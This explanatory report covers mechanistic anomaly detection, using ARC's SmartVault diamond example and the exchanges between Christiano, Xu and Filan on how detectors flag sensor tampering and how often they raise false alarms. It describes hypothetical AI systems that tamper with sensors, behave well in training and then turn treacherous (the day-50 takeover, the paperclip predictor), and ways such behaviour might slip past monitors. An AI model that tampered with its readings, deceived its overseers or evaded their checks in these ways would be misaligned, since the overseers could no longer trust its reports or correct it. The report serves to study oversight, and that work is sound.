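# When a Monitored Outcome Holds for a New Reason: Worked Cases for Anomaly Detection

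## The diamond in the vault and the question of the normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of overseeing an AI system by flagging cases where the model produced its result through an unusual mechanism, even if the input and output both look ordinary. A mechanism here is one of the distinct ways in which a model's computation, or the world it models, can produce the same result. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Most of the discussion uses the example of a diamond in a guarded vault.

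Monitored outcomes are results that an overseer checks through sensors or scores. The overseer trusts good readings because in the past they came about for a reason that people understood. If a system later produces equally good readings for some other reason, that past experience no longer justifies the trust. The new reason may be fraud, or it may be a better way of doing the job.

### The vault

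*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond, a camera that lets the owner watch the room, and many actuators that could stop even a sophisticated robbery if someone operated them in the right combination. The owner cannot operate them that way, so an AI system does it for her.

The system has two main parts. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. Because people cannot look at every forecast, the developers train another model to imitate human judgments.

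The owner can follow some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated for her, which is more or less why she has the system. She can still look at a forecast, see a diamond on its pedestal and approve the sequence.

### How choosing by appearance selects tampering

The search ranks plans by predicted footage, and nothing in this arrangement refers to the diamond itself. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can therefore rank as high as one that stops the thief. In this debate, tampering means making sensor readings or scores look good without making the thing they measure good.

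Figures in an appendix to the 2021 report suggest how strongly a search could favour tampering. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of corrupting the sensors, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time, and about half of those appearances are false. Some actions also have an innocent-looking property, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that happens to be a first step towards corrupting the camera. Given that property, the chance of tampering is 49%, and the diamond looks safe about 50% of the time. The appendix uses these numbers for another purpose, but they imply that a search for good-looking forecasts will favour actions with this property, even if no part of the system aims to lose the diamond. Nearly all the safe-looking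 diamonds the search gets that way will be the product of tampering.

Scott Alexander's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), uses a simpler version in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. A human rater sees a diamond and rewards the outcome, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves with their photos. Alexander insists that the photo fools only the rater. The AI might easily be able to stop the thief, but it would still earn more reward by cooperating.

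Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add many independent cameras and other sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. Cameras that watch one another may stop crude plans but fail against clever ones, and the owner ends up in an arms race with her own security system. A guard who walks in to check is just another sensor, since a capable enough system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a later post by Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, adds that the danger arises if tampering is easier than achieving the goal. Each round of hardening moves the point at which tampering becomes easier, so a system could work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. A long record of good readings is therefore weak evidence that the next one is accurate.

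The 2021 report acknowledges that the vault is a caricature, but real systems have since come closer to it. Christiano's 2026 post *Returning to ARC* mentions a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks this differs from an attempt to take over a government only in scale.

### From questioning the model to explaining it

ARC's first idea was to train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reasoning was that if the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must represent the doctoring somewhere. But people can supply reliable answers only for easy cases. On those, a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state gives the same answers as one that works out what a human would believe from the footage. The two give different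 answers only where the footage would fool a human, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

Christiano and colleagues considered a series of repairs and found counterexamples to the simpler ones. In an appendix, they sketched an approach they found vague but exciting, which was to examine why a model's answers are consistent with one another. Christiano turned this into a proposal in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge).

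The proposal starts from a clean training set of examples in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and people know, or at least assume, that it did. ARC would then find an explanation, written π, of why the predictor forecasts that appearance on these examples. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, the detector checks whether π still explains the forecast. If it does, the diamond appears safe for the normal reason. If it does not, the diamond appears safe for a different reason and the detector flags the case, so the overseer doesn't need a list of possible tricks.

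π has to explain why a predictor would forecast anything this specific. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, several cameras show the diamond consistently from different angles, and its position and shape hardly change over time.

One answer is that the predictor's developers trained it to match reality, and in reality the footage has these regularities. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation because it accounts for the pattern by the purpose of the training. It is true, but it doesn't help a detector, because it applies equally well to tampering. The predictor forecasts doctored footage correctly because its developers trained it to match what cameras show. A mechanistic explanation derives the pattern from only the weights (the numbers that fix what the network computes) and the properties of the inputs. Christiano argues that such an explanation should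 exist because the weights screen off the training process. Once the weights are fixed, the training makes no further difference to what the network computes.

The explanation for why the diamond stays in the vault depends on the predictor. It is short if the predictor is very simple and has lasting objects built in, one of them a diamond. A predictor that works more like a physics simulation would derive the diamond's persistence from photons reflecting off stable patterns of atoms. For such a predictor, Christiano does not expect a proof that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next. ARC is looking for a weaker form of argument, one that can be good and still turn out wrong.

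ARC has not found a satisfactory one. In 2022 Christiano wrote that ARC lacked an adequate notion of "explanation". The more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner", which nobody has turned into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The same post limits the screening-off argument. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights like that, an explanation might exist in principle but be hopeless to find, so ARC now plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help define goals by the causes of observed regularities, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently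 because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

So the proposal doesn't fully define its central term, and people argue about the term using cases where the right explanation seems clear.

### Odd inputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection, a much older method, looks for unusual measurements. Mark Xu of ARC, interviewed by Filan (2023), gives the example of a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The factory doesn't need to know what a bad widget looks like, only that the average widget is good. In the vault, a thief may have corrupted the measurements themselves, so Xu wants to compare the kind of reasoning the system performs on a new case with the kind it performed on the examples.

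Christiano's general form of the problem has three ingredients:

- a function f, which runs the model on an input and returns a number for some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe;
- a training set D, on which f varies naturally around its mean E[f];
- a new input x*.

We want to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons, the ones that explain why f varies on D, and how much comes from novel ones. Suppose f averages 0.6 on D, rising when the door is locked and falling when it is open, and that f(x*) is 0.9. If the door is locked in the new case and that accounts for the extra 0.3, the deviation is normal. If the door is open, the normal reasons would have lowered the value, so something else must have raised it. These figures are only an illustration, and real explanations will seldom split so neatly.

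An unusual input need not set off such a detector. In Xu's example, a model that learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no anomaly. An input that could have come from D can also be anomalous if the model handles it in a new way.

Christiano's example of a change in mechanism is a video predictor that secretly aims to make paperclips. On D it forecasts accurately because it has concluded that accuracy keeps it in service. Once deployed, it gives deliberately false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. Much the same parts of the network are active in both periods, but the forecasts on D vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while those after deployment vary with its strategy. Christiano hopes that a detector could pick up that change, which would make the method useful against treachery as well as tampering.

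### Two thefts that look like nothing

Take the predictor that works like a physics simulation, and write out its normal explanation in steps:

1. The diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, which small disturbances do not alter.
2. Light reflects off that arrangement towards the camera in the same way from one frame to the next.
3. The camera records the light that reaches it, so each frame matches the one before.

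In the first theft, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. In each frame, light still reflects off an object and the camera still records it, but step 1 fails because the arrangement of atoms on the pedestal did not persist. The frames match because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way, and π does not include the robber's skill.

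The case is harder if the replica matches the diamond down to the position of each atom. The arrangement is then the same after the swap as before, so a loose version of step 1 would pass. Christiano replies that step 1 normally holds because the atoms sit in a potential well, a low-energy state deep enough that small fluctuations cannot shift them. The swap was an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to end in the same arrangement. The normal explanation therefore does fail, but only if it is detailed enough to include the potential well.

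In the second theft, the robber hacks the camera. This breaks step 3, because light from whatever sits on the pedestal no longer determines the picture.

Alexander's taped photo falls between the two. The camera works perfectly, and a photo is itself a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way in every frame. Once the tape is on, all three steps still hold, but for the photo instead of the diamond. The break occurs at the moment of taping, when the source of the light changes. If there are several cameras, the reason they agree also changes, because their agreement now comes from whoever chose the photos. A detector that only compared consecutive frames from after the taping would detect no anomaly.

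The Alignment Research Center gives a general reason to expect tampering to break the normal explanation somewhere. Honest readings are coherent because they reflect a coherent world, while someone has to design a convincing fiction to be coherent. Christiano also suggests that one could plausibly define an action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason as "not stealing the diamond". He adds that the definition is beside the point and that what matters is real situations in which people appear to be safe.

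Even if we grant all of this, we can conclude only that the diamond is safe when the normal reason still applies. We cannot conclude that the diamond is gone when the reason is new.

### Safe or not, familiar or new

In every case below the cameras show a diamond.

| | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Nobody tries to steal it. The detector rightly stays silent. | A defence absent from the training examples stops a robber. A flag is a false alarm. |
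| Diamond not safe | Empty, if the training set really is clean. | The swapped fake or the hacked camera. Silence is a miss. |

The lower left cell has entries only if the training examples included some tampering, which the detector then treats as normal. A predictor may also give tampering a small probability even on clean examples. π would then include it, and ARC has a procedure for dropping such rare reasons.

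The upper right cell is the difficult case, which this report calls benign novelty. The measured outcome really is good, but it came about in a way that is absent from the training examples. Christiano saw the difficulty from the start. The Alignment Research Center post lists three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. He thought the method could probably distinguish the defence from the tampering. But if the clean training set contains no robberies, the method may also distinguish the defence from an ordinary night, and then treat it as just as suspicious as tampering. Filan raised the same objection to Xu with a different example. An AI whose task is to keep people healthy might invent new drugs, which its owners presumably want but which is unlike anything it did before. Xu agreed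 that this was in some sense "the heart of the issue". Christiano sketched a remedy that uses two sensors instead of one, but others doubt that any remedy will work.

The harm from a false alarm depends on when the detector is used. If it filters plans before the vault acts, the search discards the one defence that would have worked and chooses a more familiar one, and the robber may steal the diamond. If it raises flags during operation, people can shut the system down, investigate and retrain it on the case. This is tolerable if it happens rarely, but Christiano notes that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that people may have no adequate way to judge the case even after it is flagged. Frequent false alarms would also confine the system to methods its overseers have already seen, even though the owner built it because those methods were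 not enough.

A miss cannot occur in this cell because the diamond is safe. But an overseer who loosens the detector to let new defences pass may also let new forms of tampering through. A false alarm at least brings the case to a person's attention, whereas a missed theft looks like another success on the cameras. If the overseer later adds approved cases to the clean training set, the theft will be among the examples that define the normal reason.

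## The view that every new reason should be flagged

On the strict view, the detector flags every case in which the diamond appears safe for a reason absent from training, and people then work out whether the reason was a good one. An overseer who can't reliably tell a new defence from a new theft could take this approach, accepting false alarms in order to miss fewer thefts. It works best if the world changes slowly and somebody has time to look at the flags.

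### Keeping a list

Mark Xu, in his interview with Filan, described the procedure as the "naive thing" he wants to do. It has four steps:

1. Put every mechanism at work in the clean training set on a list of permitted mechanisms.
2. Once the system is in use, flag any case whose mechanism is not on the list.
3. Have people inspect the flagged case carefully.
4. If the mechanism is harmless, add it to the list and carry on. If it is harmful, retrain the system so that it stops using it.

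Suppose the vault's training examples contain no robberies. One night a robber arrives with a drill, and the vault plans to fill the corridor with foam. The detector flags the plan because foam is not on the list. The inspectors work out that the foam will stop the robber without touching the cameras, so they approve the plan and add foam to the list. The detector does not flag foam the next time the vault plans to use it, so the false alarm has led to one inspection. The same rule would also have sent the inspectors a plan to feed the cameras a false picture.

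The main advantage of flagging every new reason, as in Xu's widget factory, is that nobody has to know in advance what misbehaviour looks like. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) mentions the tendency of language models to flatter people, which may arise because models respond to an effect of flattery that their supervisors don't notice. A supervisor who hasn't noticed this effect would not put it on a list of forbidden mechanisms, but flagging whatever is missing from a list of permitted mechanisms can catch it anyway, unless flattery won approval during training and so got onto the permitted list.

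### How many false alarms to expect

In his case for the list, Xu assumes that new cases will keep coming from the same distribution as the training set, each independently of the others. If so, he expects a false-alarm rate of roughly one over the size of the training set, or about one in a million with a million clean examples. A harmless mechanism much more common than this would probably have turned up in training, and so would be on the list.

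The same argument applies to rare treachery. An AI system that turns on its overseers at random, with a one-in-a-billion chance per case, will probably not do so in a million training examples, so when it does, the mechanism is new and the detector flags it.

We can see where Xu's figure comes from by pooling the new case with the million old ones. All of them come from one distribution, so each of the 1,000,001 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The new case raises a false alarm only if no other case in the pool shares its mechanism. The chance of a false alarm is about one in a million if one case in the pool has a unique mechanism, and about one in a thousand if a thousand cases do. So the estimate holds only if there are few rare mechanisms and the distribution stays fixed. An overseer can roughly estimate the rate by counting the mechanisms that occur exactly once in the training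 set. Xu adds that she can lower the rate by collecting more samples and retraining.

Filan objected that strange things happen even when the distribution doesn't change. He imagined an AI journalist in the week of the 2023 mutiny in Russia, when a man began something like a coup and called it off after 24 hours. Nothing in the first million news stories resembled this. If the detector flags the journalist's response, the journalist can't do its job, but a detector that lets new responses through might also let through something terrible.

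Xu replied that the journalist can be like the model that adds larger numbers than it has ever seen. If the journalist looks at the camera footage, describes it and sends the description to the newspaper, it is doing what it did in training. If it invents a story, or pretends out of loyalty to Russia that the coup never happened, the detector should flag it. Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI system commanding the Russian army that must decide how to respond to a mutiny among its troops. We could still say that this system reasons as before, but only if we describe its reasoning so generally that the description would also fit a system always waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

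The objection affects false alarms more than misses. If the detector can identify mechanisms and a new trick was absent from training, the list catches the trick even when the distribution of cases changes. But after such a change, Xu's argument no longer limits how many harmless mechanisms are missing from the list.

### Dropping the rare reasons

A plain list permits everything that happened in training, including any tampering that slipped in. Christiano's procedure, in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, gets around this by disregarding reasons that account for very little. In its simplest form, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons that never overlap, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The detector then works as follows:

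1. Choose a small number ε such that all the bad reasons together make up at most a share ε of the total. The overseer doesn't need to know which reasons are bad.
2. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect, which means that the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
3. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out what fraction of that appearance each plausibly good set explains, and take the minimum.
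4. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the appearance, treat the case as abnormal.

Any plausibly good set of reasons could be the complete set of good reasons. If even one such set leaves out the reason the outcome holds in the new case, that reason might be bad, so the detector treats it as bad.

Taking the minimum also answers a worry that Ramana Kumar raised in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. He pointed out that an explanation found on the training set might still explain the forecasts after the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that this is acceptable as long as some other part of the explanation accounts for the training set and fails on the new case.

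Xu describes the same test with a threshold of 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training, which corresponds to ε = 0.001. The table uses that value for two imaginary training sets with illustrative probabilities.

| | Some robberies in training | Hardly any robberies in training |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.9799 | 0.9994 |
| Clever defence | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
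| Share explained without the defence | 0.98 | 0.9995 |
| Share explained without tampering | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Result for a new case of defence | Passes | Raises a flag |
| Result for a new case of tampering | Raises a flag | Raises a flag |

A plausibly good set of reasons has to explain at least 0.999. With some robberies in training, the detector gives the result the overseer wants. The reasons other than the defence explain only 0.98, so every plausibly good set includes the defence, and a new case of it passes. The detector can drop tampering, because the other reasons explain 0.9999.

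With hardly any robberies, "no theft" explains 0.9994 by itself. The detector can then drop the defence, tampering, or both from its explanation. For a new case of either kind, the minimum is zero, so the detector treats the defence exactly as it treats a hacked camera. The defence works as well as it did before, but the training set contains fewer cases where it is needed.

In this simple setting, if one reason alone accounts for the new case, the detector flags the case exactly when that reason's share of the total is ε or less. The test depends on how rare the reason is, not on whether it is harmful. Tampering that had a share of 0.002 would pass, because that share is above ε and the detector couldn't drop it.

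The overseer could try a smaller ε. In the second training set, 0.0003 would let the defence pass and still flag tampering. But she would have to know that bad reasons make up less than 0.0003 of the total, and usually she can only guess at a safe upper bound. If the defence is rarer than tampering, any ε that flags tampering also flags the defence. If the training set contains no robberies, the defence has a share of zero, and Christiano comments that the detector may then work "too well".

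Xu doubts that anyone could count seven distinct mechanisms in a real program, and expects a layered mess of constantly interacting mechanisms. For the general version, Christiano replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations, which keep some of an explanation's mechanisms and drop others. He wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, because a sub-explanation that could leave out individual cases at will could omit the new case, still cover the training set, and so trigger a flag on any new case. Limiting the number of sub-explanations is one of several problems he said ARC might fail to solve.

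Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suspected that the detector would be a second AI system, which might need a third to watch over it. Christiano answered that searching for an explanation and then for a suitable sub-explanation are problems in NP, which means that a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. An overseer therefore would not have to trust the program that found it. But a flag that follows correctly from the rules can still be a false alarm.

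### A billion kinds of object permanence

Christiano also gives an example in which the detector flags an ordinary night. Object permanence is the tendency of things to stay as they are from one moment to the next. Suppose that a predictor relies on a billion different kinds of object permanence, all equally common, instead of representing it as one general fact, and that ε is one in a billion. Tonight the diamond appears safe because of kind number 79,927,168. That kind accounts for only one billionth of the effect, so the detector can drop it, and it then can't distinguish an undisturbed diamond from tampering. The same is true of every other kind, so the detector flags every quiet night.

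Xu's plain list would do little better. A million training examples can cover at most a million of the billion kinds, so at least 99.9% of later quiet nights would depend on a kind not on the list. The cases still come from one distribution, but almost every case is the only one of its kind, and the estimate of one in a million fails completely.

Christiano considers these false alarms mild and "extremely manageable", and suggests two remedies. The first is a smaller ε, which would require the overseer to be confident that bad reasons make up less than a billionth of the total. A million clean examples can't establish that.

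His other remedy is to ask the AI system for a range of plans whose reasons match the normal mix more closely. He doesn't say how this would work, but presumably the detector would judge the plans as a batch. A plausibly good set leaves out at most a share ε of the normal mix, so it should explain nearly all of a batch with that mix, while a batch of plans for hacking the cameras would remain unexplained.

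This second remedy does not help with the clever defence, though. If the normal mix contains almost no robberies, a batch that matches it will contain almost no defences, but the owner needs a defence during a robbery.

### Two checks on the date

Some of the detector's most valuable flags concern facts that never varied in training. Filan described an AI system that follows the same plan every day, which is to behave well before day 50 and take over the world from day 50 on. He wasn't sure the takeover would count as a new mechanism, since the system would still be following the same plan.

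Xu thought that the detector would flag a system that checks whether it is before day 50. In his example, training runs until day 40 and the system stays in use until day 60. Any explanation of why the system never hurt people in training has to include the fact that this check always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so that step of the explanation no longer holds. The detector can flag this change without knowing what the system will do next.

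Christiano's procedure gives the same result. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vikrant Varma raised the concern that deceptive reasoning might be part of the normal explanation from the start. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and always chooses the truth in training. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the training behaviour. When the model later decides to lie about the diamond, the constant no longer explains its output, and the detector flags the case.

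But plenty of harmless facts are also constant in training. Xu's example is a system used in 2024 whose training examples all date from before 2023. Suppose the vault checks the year only to choose a holiday rota for its guards. In 2024 the check gives a new result, so the vault uses a rota it has never used before, and the diamond stays safe. The check conceals nothing, but the strict view still requires flagging it.

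The two checks look the same in training. Each always gives the same answer, so a sub-explanation can replace either with a constant and lose nothing. They differ in what the system does when the answer changes, and the training set contains no example of that for either check. Exempting dates from the rule wouldn't work, because the plan to take over on day 50 also depends on a date. If the overseer exempted only the year, a treacherous system could wait for the new year.

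Xu's rule of thumb is slightly stricter than Christiano's procedure. Xu would perhaps always flag a former constant that takes a new value. Christiano's procedure could let the new value pass if it made no difference to the result, because the old constant would still explain the result. This would spare the overseer some false alarms, but perhaps not many, since a new value can affect many results. Filan gave the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Its users began insisting that the year was 2023, although nobody had said so in its training, and Filan remarked that a new date "seeps into a bunch of stuff".

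The inspectors can clear a harmless check on the year once and add the new answer to the list. But moving a system from training into use probably changes many constants at once, including the date, the users and the equipment. The inspectors would then face many harmless flags just when they most need to notice a system that behaved well only in training.

### When nobody has time to look

In the interview with Filan, Xu limits the list-and-inspect procedure to a world in which things don't change too fast and the AI system doesn't have to act in ways that people don't really understand. People can then "take their time and decide" when a plan is flagged. Some emergencies, such as a meteor on its way to Earth, leave no time for this, and a robber already inside the vault leaves little. Blocking flagged plans by default can let the robber win while the inspectors are still reading, but letting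 them run by default can also let through a plan to hack the cameras.

Time may be short even without an emergency on that scale. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that in a period of dangerous AI systems, scarce human attention will limit every response, and immediate threats will use up much of it. He also says that even people who are optimistic about methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems typically expect those methods to break down at some point. People who have only untrusted advice may then fail to recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Inspectors of flagged plans would be in the same position, and if they reject whatever they can't follow, the system will keep only familiar methods.

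Christiano replies in the Alignment Research Center post that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman, and that even a restricted system would reduce significant risks. For example, the vault might operate its locks and doors in a sequence no person could follow, while the diamond shows up on camera in the usual way. He says how far one could push such a system depends on how its internal reasoning is organised.

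That seems plausible for a vault that faces ordinary robbers, but much less so for one that needs a kind of defence nobody has used before. Christiano lists it as the least important of three reasons to pursue the approach despite the false alarms. The next reason is that flagging unfamiliar situations and having people oversee them may be good enough for catching treachery, where the system doesn't necessarily have to do anything new. Xu thinks the strict version alone might deal with deceptive systems, or only some of them, but would be "not that useful" for finding out what a model knows.

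The reply also weakens the strict view. A sequence that no person could follow may well depend on mechanisms not on the list. To avoid flagging it, the detector must ignore how the vault kept the diamond safe and check how the diamond came to appear on camera. Christiano's main reason for continuing is that he sees plausible ways to build a detector that makes this distinction.

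## The view that only the sensor readings need a familiar reason

In the interview with Filan, Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason". The vault may fill the corridor with foam, build a wall or pay the thief to go away, as long as the picture still comes from light reflecting off the diamond.

### A cure, a meteor and a game of chess

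Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, raised the case of a new cancer drug. If nobody has yet cured a disease, the training set contains no cures, so a drug can't cure it "for the normal reason". Vaniver thought that wanting things done for unusual reasons was the typical important case, so a method that failed in such cases would face a central obstacle. But Vaniver allowed that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason.

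Christiano agreed. He allows the drug to keep the patient healthy for a new reason, but he wants the link between the patient's health and the camera picture to be the normal one. This rules out a treatment that lets the patient die and fakes the footage.

Vaniver was less sure about designs for a Dyson sphere, a huge structure around a star that collects its energy. That doubt seems right. People have seen many healthy patients but never a working Dyson sphere, so they have no familiar link between a working sphere and its appearance. Xu's formula helps when the result is familiar and only the method is new.

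In Xu's standard example, an AI system may need to deflect a meteor with a shield that nobody has tried, but a treacherous system might see the same meteor as a distraction that lets it start a rebellion. The strict view would flag both the shield and the rebellion. The diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. Xu's formula allows the link between the shield and people's survival to be new, but requires a familiar link between living people and the cameras that show them alive. A rebellion that killed people and faked the footage would break the second link.

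Filan then supposed that the devil appears in the vault and the system can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. So far it has protected the diamond by building walls, and it has never thought about chess. Xu conceded that the game is probably a different mechanism from a wall. The link between winning and the diamond's safety may be new, but light from the diamond must still reach the camera and produce the picture in the usual way.

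### Judging the plan without the planner

Xu adds to the predictor a policy that chooses an action and an image classifier that decides whether the forecast contains a diamond. A detector covering all three parts would probably flag the chess game, because the policy has to reason about something that was absent from its training.

Xu would therefore take the action as given and test only the predictor and the classifier. If the action leads to a diamond on camera for the normal reason, it doesn't matter how the policy came up with that action. The owner wants a system that can think of plans she can't, and it is the result of a plan that could harm her. In Christiano's version of the vault, there is hardly any policy to examine anyway, only a search through possible actions.

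Filan objected that a single trained network isn't already divided into a part that plans and a part that evaluates, and that finding the boundary might be about as hard as finding mechanisms. Xu meant a separate evaluator outside the policy, but such an evaluator must predict the future as well as the policy does. If the policy predicts that an action will disable the cameras and the evaluator doesn't, the evaluator's forecast looks normal and the theft goes ahead. Xu had no real answer, and he didn't find this particular hope especially plausible.

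Some systems learn to act without explicitly forecasting consequences. For these, Christiano's best guess was to train an extra output that answers questions about the possible consequences of a plan, and to use anomaly detection to keep the answers honest. He had thought less about this case.

Even without the policy, the chess game remains a problem because the path from the action to the picture still includes a won game, which never happened in training. To avoid flagging the game, the detector must be able to locate the diamond on that path.

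### Why one sensor is not enough

If the owner has only the camera, the explanation for a good picture is a chain of events, from the absence of robbers to the light that reaches the lens. Nothing in the picture identifies the diamond's safety as the step she cares about. The detector finds an unfamiliar chain whether a new defence changes an early step or a hacked camera changes a late one. Christiano writes in the Alignment Research Center post that the problem doesn't seem fixable with one sensor.

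Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate that registers its weight. The camera depends on light and the plate on weight, so tracing the two readings back gives separate causal chains that meet at the diamond. The chains also share an earlier cause, the absence of robbers. Christiano uses the latest cause they share, which he calls the "least common ancestor". Earlier causes may be new as long as everything after that point is familiar.

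He draws this as a causal graph in which an event happens if at least one of its causes does:

- The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it, or if a clever defence stops the thief.
- The camera looks good if the diamond is safe, or if a robber tampers with the sensors.
- The plate looks good if the diamond is safe, or if a robber tampers with the sensors.

A quiet night and a clever defence both reach the sensors through the diamond's safety, while tampering bypasses it.

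### The two-sensor rule

Nobody hands the detector this graph. It has to work from an explanation of why the camera and the plate so often look good together. Christiano's proposed rule has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why both sensors look good together on the training set.
2. Consider the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of that effect, as with the plausibly good sets on the strict view.
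3. Keep only those that also account for the camera reading by itself and the plate reading by itself on the new input.
4. If any of those fails to account for both readings together on the new input, flag the case.

Suppose there were no robberies in training, and tonight the vault builds a wall that stops a robber. On the strict view, the wall played no part in training, so a sub-explanation can leave it out and the detector raises a flag. Under the new rule, a sub-explanation without the wall can't account for either reading tonight, because the robber would have taken the diamond. Every sub-explanation left after step 3 therefore includes the wall and the diamond's safety.

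The table shows which links a sub-explanation keeps if the detector is trying to leave the two readings unexplained as a pair.

| Link | Keep or drop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Keep | It accounts for the quiet nights in training. |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Keep | On a night with a defence, neither reading has an explanation without it. |
| Diamond safe → each sensor looks good | Keep | Both readings normally depend on it. |
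| Variation in the diamond's safety → sensors vary together | Keep | It accounts for nearly all of the agreement in training. |
| Tampering → each sensor looks good | Keep | On a night with tampering, neither reading has an explanation without it. |
| Variation in tampering → sensors vary together | Drop | It adds almost nothing to the agreement in training. |

On a night with tampering, this sub-explanation accounts for the camera and plate readings separately but not together, so the detector flags the case. The case passes on a night with a clever defence because the diamond's safety accounts for both readings.

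Filan found step 4 odd, because if the camera shows a diamond and the plate shows a diamond, then obviously both do. Xu admitted that it sounds absurd, but he hopes for a kind of explanation that doesn't have to draw every obvious conclusion from its own parts. We can think of such an explanation as an estimate with separate terms for how often the camera looks good, how often the plate does, and how much more often they look good together than two unrelated sensors would.

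In Xu's example, the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor looks good half the time. Two unrelated sensors would both look good a quarter of the time, but these two both look good half the time because they respond to the same diamond. To explain that difference, we need the term for the diamond's joint effect on the sensors, but we hardly need one for two separate faults that happen to coincide.

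### Five levers

Xu gives a small example of how the rule would guide a search. A robber is coming, and training included no robbers. The predictor receives the positions of five levers, all of which are initially off. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the first sensor show a diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the second. Each lever costs $1 to flip.

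A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors show a diamond will choose levers 4 and 5 for $2, and the robber takes the diamond. The wall would have cost $3. The strict view doesn't help the search, because it flags both plans. The two-sensor rule gives these results:

| Levers flipped | Cost | Diamond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Stolen | Raises a flag |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Safe | Passes |
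| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $4 | Safe | Passes |
| All five | $5 | Safe | Raises a flag |

Xu remarked that flipping levers 4 and 5 as well as building the wall doesn't really matter. The extra flips make no difference to the diamond, but Christiano's rule would seem to flag a plan that includes them. A sub-explanation can attribute one reading to lever 4 and the other to lever 5, leave out the wall, and then fail to account for both readings together. This false alarm does little harm, since the $3 plan passes and a search for the cheapest acceptable plan will choose it.

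An example with made-up numbers shows why the detector can drop the coincidence of two faults. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time in training, and both sensors always register it when it is there. When it is absent, each sensor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a diamond by mistake.

- Each sensor shows a diamond with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005.
- Both show one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.5000005.
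- Two unrelated sensors would both show one with probability 0.5005², or about 0.2505.

Joint glitches make up 0.0000005 of the 0.5000005 training effect, about one millionth. A sub-explanation that assumes glitches never coincide therefore still accounts for 99.9999% of the effect, well above Xu's threshold of 99.9%. But when somebody flips levers 4 and 5, only the coincidence accounts for both readings, so the same sub-explanation misses the entire effect. Xu says to be suspicious whenever an omission removes so little of the effect on average in training but so much of it on one particular input.

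Christiano states the rule in terms of covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Here it is 0.5000005 − 0.5005², or about 0.2495. All of it comes from the diamond being there on some nights and not on others, because the glitches are independent of each other.

So the training set needs some nights without a diamond, which means the owner would have to take hers out occasionally. If the diamond were there every night, the covariance would be zero, and an explanation based on covariance could not connect the two sensors to one object.

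### One act that fools both sensors

The example is convenient because each sensor can be manipulated separately. Filan asked about a capable AI system whose goal is simply for the diamond to appear safe. If the system usually achieves that goal, that one fact predicts both readings, and the detector can explain them without assuming a coincidence.

Xu replied that an explanation needs more detail than this. Wanting a result doesn't guarantee that a particular action produces it, so the explanation must show how the action affects each sensor. Such an explanation contains two manipulations, and the detector can still assume that they never happen together. But he found it compelling to count "the AI wanted it" as a valid explanation, and he called this area confusing.

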